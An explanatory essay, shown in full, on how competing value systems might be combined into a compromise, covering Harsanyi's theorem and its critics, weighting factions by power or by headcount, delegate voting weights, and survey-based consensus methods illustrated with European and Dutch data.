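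Commenters on the post pointed out that a procedure can choose a Pareto-optimal option every time without maximising any one weighted sum, because the weights that fit its choices may change with the options available. Suppose two parties always choose the best option that gives them equal utility. In one situation they can reach any pair of non-negative utilities with x + y = 10, and choose (5, 5). In another they can reach any pair with 2x + y = 10, and choose (3.33, 3.33). The first choice maximises a weighted sum only if x and y have equal weights, and the second only if x has twice the weight of y.

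One reply is that the parties should choose their whole procedure in advance. If the two situations are equally likely, equal shares give each party an expected utility of about 4.17. A fixed sum with weights of 1.5 and 1 selects (10, 0) in the first situation and (0, 10) in the second, which gives each party an expected utility of 5. Both parties therefore do better with fixed weights, as long as they agree on how likely the situations are and keep to the arrangement after one of them has lost. If the probabilities change, the weights they should choose may change too. The argument supports fixed weights more strongly for a group that commits in advance than for a single decision the parties already face.

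### Sums of utilities and sums of vectors

Harsanyi's formula is linear in utilities, but those utilities need not be linear in happiness, knowledge or any other outcome dimension. If one faction's utility is the square root of the amount of happiness and another's is the amount of knowledge, the theorem still applies, and the group's utility is a weighted sum of the two. No summed vector can represent that total, because each additional unit of happiness adds less value than the last.

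Harsanyi's theorem therefore justifies Tomasik's sum of vectors only if we also assume that each faction's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a dot product. This assumption covers gambles as well as trade-offs, so each faction must be indifferent between 50 units of knowledge for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. A faction could value every unit of knowledge equally and still prefer the certain 50, but then its value vector would not represent its utility in Harsanyi's sense.

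The theorem also does not determine the weights. Mongin and Pivato report that Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that the weights depend on the utility functions an observer chooses for each individual. He later proposed choosing functions that make all the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that none of the theorem's premises supports that choice. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, likewise concludes that the theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism.

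Harsanyi had another argument for equal weights. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that he thought impartiality led to the average of everyone's utilities without a separate assumption of equality. Someone imagines choosing for a society without knowing which member they will be, with an equal chance of being each. Maximising expected utility then means maximising the average. But equal weights mean little until the units of utility are fixed, so even this argument needs a common scale. Factions in a negotiation also know who they are, and their weights usually come from something else, such as their power or numbers.

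### Whether these utilities measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, while Harsanyi added up numbers that describe how people choose between gambles.

Mongin and Pivato illustrate the difference with someone who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In her utility function, the step from $500 to $1,000 must be smaller than the step from nothing to $500. This doesn't show that the second $500 would satisfy her less than the first, because the cube of her expected utility also represents her preferences. It puts all lotteries in the same order but can change which step is larger. The original function is special only because it lets us calculate the value of a gamble as an average. Weymark considered the choice of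 that function arbitrary, so he attached no importance to the linear sum it produces for the group's utility.

Whether a group adds utilities or welfare can change what it does. Suppose each person's welfare is a definite quantity, and the utility her choices between gambles reveal is its square root. One policy gives two people welfare levels of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The sum of utilities favours the equal policy by 12 to 10, but the sum of welfare favours the unequal one by 100 to 72. Harsanyi's theorem would then support a view that gives extra weight to the worse off, which is not what he set out to defend.

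Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply on Harsanyi's behalf. They start with an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare and has no views yet about gambles. They then assume that she can extend her ranking to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Her utility for an outcome must now be some increasing function *f* of total welfare. By Harsanyi's theorem, it must also be a sum of the individuals' utilities, each of which is an increasing function *fᵢ* of that person's own welfare zᵢ. With the weights absorbed into these functions,

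*f*(z₁ + … + zₙ) = *f*₁(z₁) + … + *fₙ*(zₙ).

If welfare levels can vary freely enough, the only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are straight lines with the same slope. Square roots fail, for instance, because welfare levels of (100, 0) and (50, 50) have the same total, but their square roots add up to 10 and 14.1. Utility and welfare therefore differ only in their zero point and unit. Fleurbaey and Mongin use this result to show that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

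The reply depends heavily on the assumption that the utilitarian can extend her ranking at all. If people's utilities were square roots of their welfare, she could not rank certain outcomes by total welfare and also respect unanimous preferences among gambles. Someone who agrees with Sen can accept the proof and say that this is our situation. Fleurbaey and Mongin present the result as an answer to Sen's criticism, not as a proof of utilitarianism.

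Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning. People could say that one life went better than another, but their usage didn't settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi proposed a way to make a vague quantity precise and didn't confuse utility with some other precise quantity. Greaves thinks the remaining dispute is about words. She concludes only tentatively that "well-being" was indeterminate, and Sen would disagree, because he thought that introspection gives us some access to the size of welfare differences.

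Sen's objection matters less if the factions want a deal that each will accept in place of an uncertain fight. Utilities based on gambles are the right numbers for that purpose, because they show which risks each side would rather avoid. The objection is more serious if the factions want the compromise to reflect how much each of them has at stake.

### Diamond's case for a fair lottery

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that a group must maximise expected utility. Suppose a group has one indivisible good, worth 1 to whichever of two people receives it. It can give the good to A or toss a coin. With equal weights, the expected total is 1 either way, so a weighted sum provides no reason to toss the coin. If A's weight is even slightly larger than B's, tossing the coin lowers the expected total. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives B a "fair shake".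 Machina gave a similar example of a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them.

Harsanyi answered that groups should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. Sen replied that this begs the question, since Diamond's case is meant to test whether those standards are right. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" had already given each person an equal chance of being A or B, so the group does not need a second lottery. Mongin and Pivato cite a response by Simon Grant and colleagues, who argue that chances about who one will be and chances about what will happen need not obey the same axioms. The lottery argument also seems unlikely to satisfy a faction that already knows it is B.

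Giving up expected utility would not be enough to defend Diamond's view. Whichever way the coin lands, one person gets the good and the other does not. If the group considers those two results equally good, the toss always leads to something exactly as good as giving the good to A. To prefer the toss, the group must reject the very weak principle that one option cannot be better than another if it turns out no better in any possible case.

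The group could instead count a fair chance as part of the outcome. The two options then have different outcomes, and each faction can give fairness its own weight in the sum. As with the balance of a life, though, the parties could not trade this new dimension separately.

Even people who care about equality will not always favour the lottery. In an example that Mongin and Pivato take from Adler and Sanchirico, one option gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1 for certain. The other uses a coin toss to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The toss makes their expected utilities equal, at 2 each, but it makes the actual result more unequal. Both options total 4, so a plain sum ranks them equally.

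### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Without that assumption, its premises can conflict. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, a water project would benefit A by 20 and harm B by 25 if the next decade is wet, and benefit B by 20 and harm A by 25 if it is dry. A thinks the probability of a wet decade is 60%, and B thinks the probability of a dry one is 60%. Each expects a gain of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both want the project. But with equal weights, the total is −5 in either case, so an observer who adds up the utilities must reject the project whatever she believes about the weather.

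Changing the weights can fix one such case but not all of them. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved an impossibility result for people with differing beliefs in 1979, and Mongin proved a version closer to Harsanyi's theorem in 1995. Suppose two people and the group all maximise expected utility, each using their own probabilities, and the group respects unanimity. If the two people agree about at least one choice and have different utilities, no weights and group probabilities can meet these conditions unless the two people have identical probabilities.

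Many economists blame the unanimity premise. In the example, A and B want the project for opposite reasons, and at least one of them is misjudging the weather. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed requiring a group to respect unanimity only when the parties agree on all the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

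Mongin and Pivato show that this remedy can also go wrong. A and B both start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for three possible states of the world. A then learns that the third state is false, and B learns that the first is false. A now gives the first state a probability of 0.96, B gives the third state 0.96, and both give the second state 0.04. One bet pays 100 in the first or third state, and another pays 100 in the second. Both think the first bet has a 96% chance of paying, so the group should choose it even under the restricted rule. But their combined information shows that the second state is the true one.

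Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep the unanimity premise and give up fixed weights instead. In their example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this.

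A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot carry out the arrangement. It gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least two thirds of the total, and gives Bob the whole cake only if her weight is at most one third. Her weight is the same whatever the cake's colour, so the robot cannot meet both conditions.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the robot observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 3. When the parties have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward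 negotiable reinforcement learning*, adds that the machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party.

If three independent observations like the colour of the cake all turned out as Alice predicted, the weights would be 729 to 1 in her favour. Bob's values would then count for almost nothing, although his only fault was poor forecasting. He agreed to this because he expected to win. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree, which rules out the simplest case, where one side knows something the other does not. If the parties treated each other's opinions as evidence, as Tomasik hopes very rational agents will, many of these bets would disappear.

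### Whether an average is worse than its parts

Phil Goetz made a different kind of objection on LessWrong. He thinks that each person's values have adapted to one another, through evolution or reflection, and that averaging across people undoes that adaptation.

In Goetz's model, each person holds each value with a strength from 0 to 1. Each pair of values has a connection from −1 to 1, which measures how far the two recommend the same behaviour. The model calculates a person's internal conflict by multiplying the strengths of each pair by their connection, adding the results and reversing the sign so that lower numbers mean less conflict.

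Suppose there are three values, P, Q and R. P agrees fully with Q, Q agrees fully with R, and P and R are opposed, so the connections are 1, 1 and −1. One person holds these values with strengths (1, 1, 0) and another with strengths (0, 1, 1), and each has a conflict of −1. Their average is (0.5, 1, 0.5), with a conflict of −(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25) = −0.75, so it is less consistent than either person's own values. It is also unstable, because raising the strength of P to 1 lowers the conflict to −1.

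Goetz also proved, more generally, that the average of everyone's values has exactly as much conflict as we would expect in a person who took each value from someone chosen at random. If real people's values fit together better than that, picking one person at random gives less conflict, on average, than averaging everyone.

The proof is sound, but low conflict is a doubtful goal. A shopper who wants large loaves and low prices has conflicting values, since large loaves cost more, yet she has no reason to stop wanting either. A faction that cares only about paperclips has no internal conflict, but that gives others little reason to adopt its values. Goetz's strengths also cannot be negative, so they cannot represent two people wanting opposite amounts of the same thing, and averaging them cannot cancel a dispute as it did for A and B.

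Choosing one value system would also leave the other factions with whatever the winner happened to give them, so they would have little reason to agree. The instability is more worrying if a group's members intend to adopt the average as their own values, because they may gradually revise it until it favours one side. Factions that only sign an agreement can keep their own values and hold each other to its terms.

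## Weighting by power or by number of holders

Factions that sign such an agreement must also decide how much weight each one gets, which Harsanyi's theorem does not determine. The two options are to weight each faction by its power, as Tomasik suggests, or by the number of people who hold its values, as Hutter suggests.

### Power as the chance of winning

Tomasik measures a faction's power by its probability of winning if the parties fought for complete control. He expects this probability to be roughly proportional to the faction's financial, political, cultural and technological resources, with an allowance for future growth. A faction with a 75% chance of winning would get a weight of 0.75. He argues that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power" because a faction that could expect more from fighting has no reason to agree to one. He admits that this conflicts with the democratic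 intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but sees no way around it.

In support, he cites the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why states ever fight, given that war is costly to both sides. Suppose two states can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with even chances. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, let *p* be state A's chance of winning against state B, and let c_A and c_B be their costs of war as fractions of the stake. If neither side minds risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − c_A and *p* + c_B.

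Fearon's result gives a range of possible settlements and doesn't pick a point within it, though Tomasik takes it to mean that the settlement should fall roughly at *p*. The range need not be centred on *p*. If war would cost A $20 and B only $5, A will accept anything above $30 and B will insist on more than $45. A's share must then be between $30 and $55, mostly below what its 50% chance of winning suggests. In one of Fearon's models, A makes a single demand that B can only accept or fight, and A gets the top of the range, *p* + c_B. A faction's share can therefore depend on how well it can bear a fight and on who makes the last offer, as well as on who would win.

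### A case where the two rules disagree

Hutter's suggestion gives every person the same weight, regardless of their money or weapons. Suppose 900 villagers and 100 mill owners share a river, and the outcome dimensions are fish and electricity. Each villager has the value vector (2, 1) and each owner has (1, 2), so all the vectors have the same length. A new dam would change the outcome by (−3, +4), and removing an old weir would change it by (+3, −2). The owners have most of the money and all the armed guards, and would have a 75% chance of winning a struggle for the river.

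| Action | Villagers' score | Owners' score | Total by numbers (0.9 and 0.1) | Total by power (0.25 and 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam | −2 | 5 | −1.3 | 3.25 |
| Remove the weir | 4 | −1 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

The compromise is to remove the weir if the value systems are weighted by number of holders, but to build the dam if they are weighted by power. The two options' totals are equal when the owners' weight is exactly one half, so the dam is chosen if the owners have more than half of whatever the weights measure.

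Power weights do not guarantee a stable result here. If the winner of a fight would choose its favourite action, the villagers' expected value from fighting is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−2) = −0.5, which is better than the −2 they get from the dam. Tomasik used power weights because nobody will sign a deal that is worse for them than a fight, but a power-weighted sum can produce such a deal. Bargaining rules are designed to avoid this.

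### Measuring power

The parties may disagree about who is stronger, and that alone can rule out a deal, as with the ecologists and welfarists. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to about 1.5 rather than 1, so they can't both serve as shares of power.

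Japan had good intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not convince the Russians by telling them this, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. Fearon shows that in his model, statements that involve no risk or sacrifice do not change the other side's demands, because a weak state would say the same things as a strong one. Mobilising troops is more convincing, but it can start the war that both sides wanted to avoid. Weighting by number of holders has an advantage here, because the number of holders is easier to check than a secret plan.

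The parties must also choose whether to weight by present power or by expected future power. Tomasik compares a growing movement to a startup that receives an offer from a larger firm. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small now but could grow a lot, so he would not accept a poor deal early. He also points out that waiting is risky. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

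Fearon's analysis of shifting power shows why a declining faction may fight now rather than wait. Suppose two factions are dividing something worth 1 every year, and each year of delay reduces its present value by a tenth, so having all of it forever is worth 10. The declining faction has a 70% chance of winning a fight now but only 20% from next year onwards, and fighting loses it 1 either way. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, its rival will offer just enough next year to prevent a fight, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, even if the declining faction gets everything this year.

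Both factions would do better under a permanent 70–30 split than by fighting now, but the rising faction cannot credibly promise to keep to it once it is stronger. If weights follow current power, a declining faction therefore has a reason to attack early. Fixed weights avoid this problem only if someone can enforce them.

A compromise may also change who is powerful. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A settlement that looks acceptable when the parties are weighted by their current power can be a bad one if it hands over the sources of future power.

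Finally, power weights reward anyone who acquires more power. If two equally strong factions each spend 20 of their 100 units of wealth on weapons or lobbying, their weights stay at one half and they have used up 40 units between them. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord to avoid such waste. Charities on opposite sides of gun control or abortion would agree to redirect some of their opposing spending to a cause that both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this. He suggests this is partly because one side may achieve more per dollar, and the less effective side doesn't want to admit it by agreeing to redirect more money than its opponent.

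### Stable settlements and just ones

Even a perfect measure of power would not show that the strong deserve more. Fearon's argument is about which terms rational parties would accept, and people accept unjust terms when the alternative is worse. If a small group seizes the government, weighting by power gives it most of what it wants as soon as its control is secure.

Still, the costs of fighting leave some room for fairness. Suppose the villagers and owners are dividing 100 units of money, and a fight would cost each side 20. The villagers would accept anything above 0.25 × 100 − 20 = 5, and the owners anything above 55. The villagers could therefore receive almost 45, well above the 25 that matches their chance of winning, without giving the owners a reason to fight. If the villagers received 90, their share by headcount, the owners would do better by fighting.

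Institutions can narrow the gap between the two rules. Where the army and police obey election results, a value system's power depends largely on how many supporters it has. This weakens Tomasik's conclusion, because people can partly change how far compromises depend on force.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion, while over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. The article warns that advanced AI could make power far more concentrated than it has ever been.

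Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives a reason besides unfairness to worry about this. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good and doesn't value anyone else's. Acting alone, everyone makes simulations. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

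The same result follows from adding value vectors. If each person puts a weight of 1 on their own simulations and 0.001 on the shared good, and a million people count equally, the sum has a weight of 1 on each person's simulations and 1,000 on the shared good. If the faction weights are instead shares of power that add up to 1, the shared good always has a total weight of 0.001, and each person's simulations have a weight equal to that person's share of power. The shared good then has the largest weight only if nobody holds more than a thousandth of the power.

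Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed, provided people can coordinate. Each person would prefer the others to pay for the shared good, so coordination would probably require taxes. The conclusion also depends on people being willing to spend more on shared goods when others join in, and someone who always spends a fixed fraction of their wealth on them will not. A widely shared aim may also be bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

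*The value of moral diversity* (2026), a second Forethought essay, tries to estimate how many people should hold power. In one of its models, most powerholders care little about distant galaxies, 1 in 10,000 wants to use them in the morally best way, and another 1 in 10,000 wants an incompatible use. The last two groups divide the galaxies' resources, and the value of the future is the share that goes to the first of them. With 100 powerholders, usually neither group has a member, so the expected value is about 1% of the maximum. With 10,000 it is about 43%, and adding more people can't raise it above 50%.

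Other models in the essay add the benefits of arguing with equals and the danger that one powerholder might destroy everything. The overall estimate of the best number of powerholders is 10,000 to a million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought says these figures depend heavily on guesses, and the true number is probably higher because the models leave out fairness and the illegitimacy of coups. The case against rule by a handful of people is stronger than the case for any exact number. But even a million is only about one living person in 8,000, so these models alone do not support equal weights for everyone.

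### Who counts, and how much they care

Number weights avoid some of these problems but raise others, such as how to account for people caring about a decision to different degrees. Suppose a new road would benefit 60 people by 1 each and harm 40 people by 5 each. A majority vote would approve the road. A number-weighted sum would reject it (60 − 200 = −140), but only if the common scale preserves the difference between 1 and 5. If the parties scale everyone's scores to the same variance within this one decision, the total becomes positive and they build the road. Whether number weights ignore how much people care therefore depends on the earlier choice of scale.

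Another problem is that some of those affected cannot state any values. In the dispute between the ecologists and the welfarists, both rules give weight only to the human factions, so the animals matter only as far as one of those factions cares about them. Counting each animal as a holder would require someone to write its value vector. Insects would also outnumber people so heavily that deciding which animals to count would practically settle the dispute. Forethought raises a similar concern that future deals made only among humans might fund societies of happy humans even if other kinds of minds could get more joy or fulfilment from the same resources.

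### Splitting a faction and recruiting for it

Under weighting by number of holders, a faction cannot gain influence by splitting in two. If the 900 villagers split into two groups of 450, their vectors still sum to 450 × (2, 1) + 450 × (2, 1) = (1800, 900). Under a rule of one vote per faction, the split would double their influence. Splitting also leaves a power-weighted sum unchanged if the two halves together are as powerful as the whole, though two small armies may be weaker than one large one.

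Recruiting does change the sum, so the owners could get their dam by winning over more than 400 villagers or by bringing in more than 800 people who share their values. Tomasik distinguishes persuasion that people welcome, such as evidence and clear arguments, from underhanded methods, such as deceptive images and smears. An open-minded person benefits from hearing a good argument, so this kind of recruiting can be good for everyone. Underhanded recruiting harms the losing side as much as it helps the winner, and two groups that rely on it would both gain if both cut back.

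A faction can also add holders without persuading anyone, for instance by having more children. This would be even easier for the people in Forethought's example who want simulations of themselves. If each simulation counted as a holder, they would gain influence by getting what they wanted. The parties could prevent this by fixing the count on the day they sign, but then nobody born later would have a say.

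Merging can also change the sum if the members disagree. Suppose 50 people care only about fish, with the vector (1, 0), and 50 care only about electricity, with (0, 1). Counted separately, they contribute (50, 50). If they form one party, their average vector is (0.5, 0.5). Scaling this to a length of one gives (0.71, 0.71), and multiplying by 100 people gives (71, 71). The merger has increased their influence by 41%, although nobody's values have changed. Scaling each person's vector before averaging, and not rescaling the average, prevents this. The average is shorter the more the members disagree.

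### Factions represented by delegates

A delegate who can only vote yes or no hides disagreement in the same way. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) looked for the weights that maximise the expected total utility of all citizens when each country sends one delegate. If all citizens care equally about the outcome, a delegate's weight should be the expected number of citizens who agree with the vote minus the expected number who disagree. In a country where 62% agree and 38% disagree, the difference is 24% of the population.

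In the main example, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Each citizen is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, and gets 1 if that option wins and −1 if it loses. Delegates follow the majority at home. When the third country's delegate votes yes, all three citizens agree with probability 0.25, and otherwise they split two to one. Supporters therefore outnumber opponents by an average of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, so the right weights are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two delegates can then outvote the third, and expected total utility is 1.75. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 would let the largest country decide every vote, and expected total utility would fall to 1.5.

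When voters in a large population are independent, the majority's surplus over the minority grows with the square root of the population. The surplus is about 800 people in a country of one million and 1,600 in one of four million, so a country with four times the people should get only twice the weight. Lionel Penrose proposed a square-root rule of this kind in 1946. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* gives another justification for the rule, which is that square-root weights minimise the expected difference between the council's vote and the popular vote if voters are independent.

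But voters are rarely independent, so Barberà and Jackson model each country as a set of blocs, such as farmers or union members, and assume that everyone in a bloc votes the same way. If all blocs are the same size, large countries have more of them and the square-root rule still holds approximately. If every country has the same number of blocs, large countries have larger ones, and the weights should be proportional to population.

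The European Union has considered both kinds of weights. Weights based on blocs of one million people explain 96% of the variation in the voting weights of the Nice Treaty of 2000, compared with 81% for population alone. The draft constitution of 2003 used weights proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson do not say which was better, because that depends on how opinions are distributed within countries. A faction whose members share one value system should get weight in proportion to its size, while a broad coalition that sends a single delegate should get less than a proportional share.

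The weights that maximise total utility can also treat people very unequally. If the third country in the example has seven citizens, its weight is 2.19, more than the other two countries' combined weight. The citizens of the two small countries then never affect the result, even though the rule counts everyone's utility equally.

### Credence and frequency

A person who is uncertain between moral theories weights each theory by her credence in it, and these weights can differ from those based on power or number of holders. If an outside judge thought it 60% likely that the mill owners' values were correct, she would choose the dam, even though nine people in ten disagreed, and no matter which side had the guns. She might take the villagers' numbers as evidence that they are right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how they came to their views.

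Some writers have also proposed a compromise, called superrational cooperation, among agents who are too far apart ever to communicate. Agents who reason in very similar ways treat their decisions as linked, and each promotes the others' values, assuming that similar agents elsewhere will do the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a self-described "half-baked and unpolished" post, starts by weighting each value system by how common it is among such agents and how influential its holders are. Distant agents cannot fight one another, so influence here has to mean the ability to help, not the chance of winning.

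The post then adjusts these weights so that all the value systems gain about equally, after scaling for variance. Otherwise, agents would spend their effort on the values that are easiest to satisfy and neglect the rest. A rare value system that is hard to help could therefore get more weight than its frequency alone would give it.

Nobody can survey distant civilisations, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests starting with the value systems people hold on Earth. It would then reduce differences due to historical accident, perhaps with surveys of people's moral intuitions. The result would rest on a guess about how well humans represent minds nobody has observed. The scheme also works only if distant agents' decisions are linked.

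## Computing a shared value system from survey data

Computer scientists have used existing survey answers to calculate shared value systems. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) did this for 34 European countries. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a Dutch consultation on energy policy. Both papers are about which values an AI system should follow when the people it affects disagree, but the method would work for any group.

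A value system here consists of a table scoring how far each action promotes or harms each value, often from −1 to 1, and a set of preferences among the values. Tomasik's vectors contain only weights, so everyone who uses them must agree on what an action changes. With the table, people can disagree about that too. For example, Lera-Leri and colleagues point out that wearing black to a funeral promotes respect in Western cultures, while Asian cultures favour white.

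### Distance and the parameter *p*

The consensus is the value system with the smallest total distance to everyone's own. For a single number in the table, the method chooses the *x* that minimises

U(*x*) = [w₁|t₁ − *x*|ᵖ + … + wₙ|tₙ − *x*|ᵖ]^(1/*p*),

where t₁ is the first person's answer, w₁ is that person's weight, and so on. For a whole table, the sum also runs over all the entries. The parameter *p* sets how heavily large disagreements count. A gap of 0.6 counts twice as much as a gap of 0.3 when *p* is 1, and four times as much when *p* is 2.

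Suppose three people with equal weight put 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on a value.

| Possible consensus | Sum of gaps (*p* = 1) | Sum of squared gaps (*p* = 2) | Largest gap (*p* → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.8** | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.38** | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.41 | **0.4** |

For *p* = 1, the consensus is the median, 0.2. For *p* = 2, it is the mean, 0.4. As *p* goes to infinity, only the largest gap matters, and the consensus approaches 0.5, halfway between the two extremes. If the third person exaggerates and answers 1 instead of 0.9, the median stays at 0.2, but the mean rises to 0.43 and the midpoint to 0.55.

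When *p* is 2, the sum of squares is smallest where its slope is zero, so w₁(t₁ − *x*) + … + wₙ(tₙ − *x*) = 0. This gives

*x* = (w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

For *p* = 2, the consensus of the value vectors is their weighted sum divided by the total weight. The division doesn't change which action scores highest, so if everyone agrees on what each action does, this consensus leads to the same choice as adding the weighted vectors.

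Weights have no effect when *p* is infinite. If the person who answered 0.9 has a weight of 3, the consensus moves to 0.9 for *p* = 1 and to 0.6 for *p* = 2, but it stays at 0.5 for *p* = ∞. The formula in effect multiplies each gap by the *p*th root of the weight. For a weight of 3, this root is 1.73 when *p* is 2, 1.12 when *p* is 10 and 1.01 when *p* is 100. The root of any positive weight approaches 1 as *p* grows, so when *p* is infinite a faction of ten has as much influence as a faction of a million.

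### Religion and divorce in 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues used three questions from the European Values Study, a large survey of people's beliefs. One asked how important religion was in the respondent's life. They took the share of a country's respondents who called it important as that country's preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness", which ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The other two asked whether divorce can be justified and whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. They rescaled those answers to run from −1 to 1 and used the answers of religious and non-religious people to fill in each country's table of actions.

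In the 2024 paper, Lera-Leri and colleagues calculated the consensus once with equal weights for all countries and once with weights proportional to population. The table shows the resulting preference for religiosity, where 0.5 means indifference.

| *p* | Equal weights | Population weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, permissiveness comes first for *p* = 1 and *p* = 2, because large countries such as Germany, France and Britain prefer it, but religiosity comes first for *p* = 3. The judgement of homosexual parents by the standard of permissiveness also falls, from 0.187 for *p* = 1 to −0.077 for *p* = ∞, while the judgements of divorce stay positive. When *p* is infinite, the preference of 0.58 is the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.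 Between *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞, Georgia's distance to the weighted consensus falls from 0.50 to 0.36, while Germany's rises from 0.08 to 0.22.

Lera-Leri and colleagues offer the study as a simplified illustration, and some of its results show less than they seem to. With 34 equally weighted countries, the median is not unique. Any number between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 has the same total distance to the countries' answers, so the data do not determine which value comes first for *p* = 1. Each country's preference is the share of its people who consider religion important, so the population-weighted mean of 0.495 estimates that share across all 34 countries combined. It does not measure how much anyone cares about religion compared with anything else.

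### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

In 2020 the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents what mattered for its future energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six options and gave written reasons. The most popular option, having the municipality take the lead, averaged 29 points. Letting residents generate their own energy averaged 22, and becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands averaged 5.

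Analysts found five values in the written reasons: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. For each resident, they estimated a table with a 1 if a value was relevant to an option and a 0 if not. A value's importance was the total points the resident gave to the options it was relevant to. If someone gave 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four options, and self-determination was relevant only to the first two of these, it scored 70. The analysts then ranked each resident's five values by score, with 1 as the top rank.

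Lera-Leri and colleagues combined 795 of these value systems with equal weights. The consensus positions were:

| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

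As *p* rises, all five values move towards position 3, the middle of the ranking. At *p* = ∞ they all tie, so the consensus doesn't rank any value above another.

The tables of values and options lose even more information. For *p* = 2, each entry is the share of residents who thought the value was relevant to the option. For example, 45% thought leadership was relevant to the municipality taking the lead, and 40% thought self-determination was relevant to residents generating their own energy. No entry reached 50%, so for *p* = 1 every entry of the consensus is 0. For *p* = ∞ every entry is 0.5, because at least one resident had a 1 there and at least one had a 0. The tables for *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞ don't distinguish between the options, so they couldn't help the municipality choose.

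In the ranking, including the minority by moving from *p* = 1 to *p* = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a resident's position for a value and the consensus position from 3 to 2, and raised the average gap only modestly, by up to 8%. In the tables, the largest gap halved from 1 to 0.5, but the average gap rose to 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the rise in the average as sevenfold, though their published averages imply a starting point of about 0.09, which makes the rise a little over fivefold.

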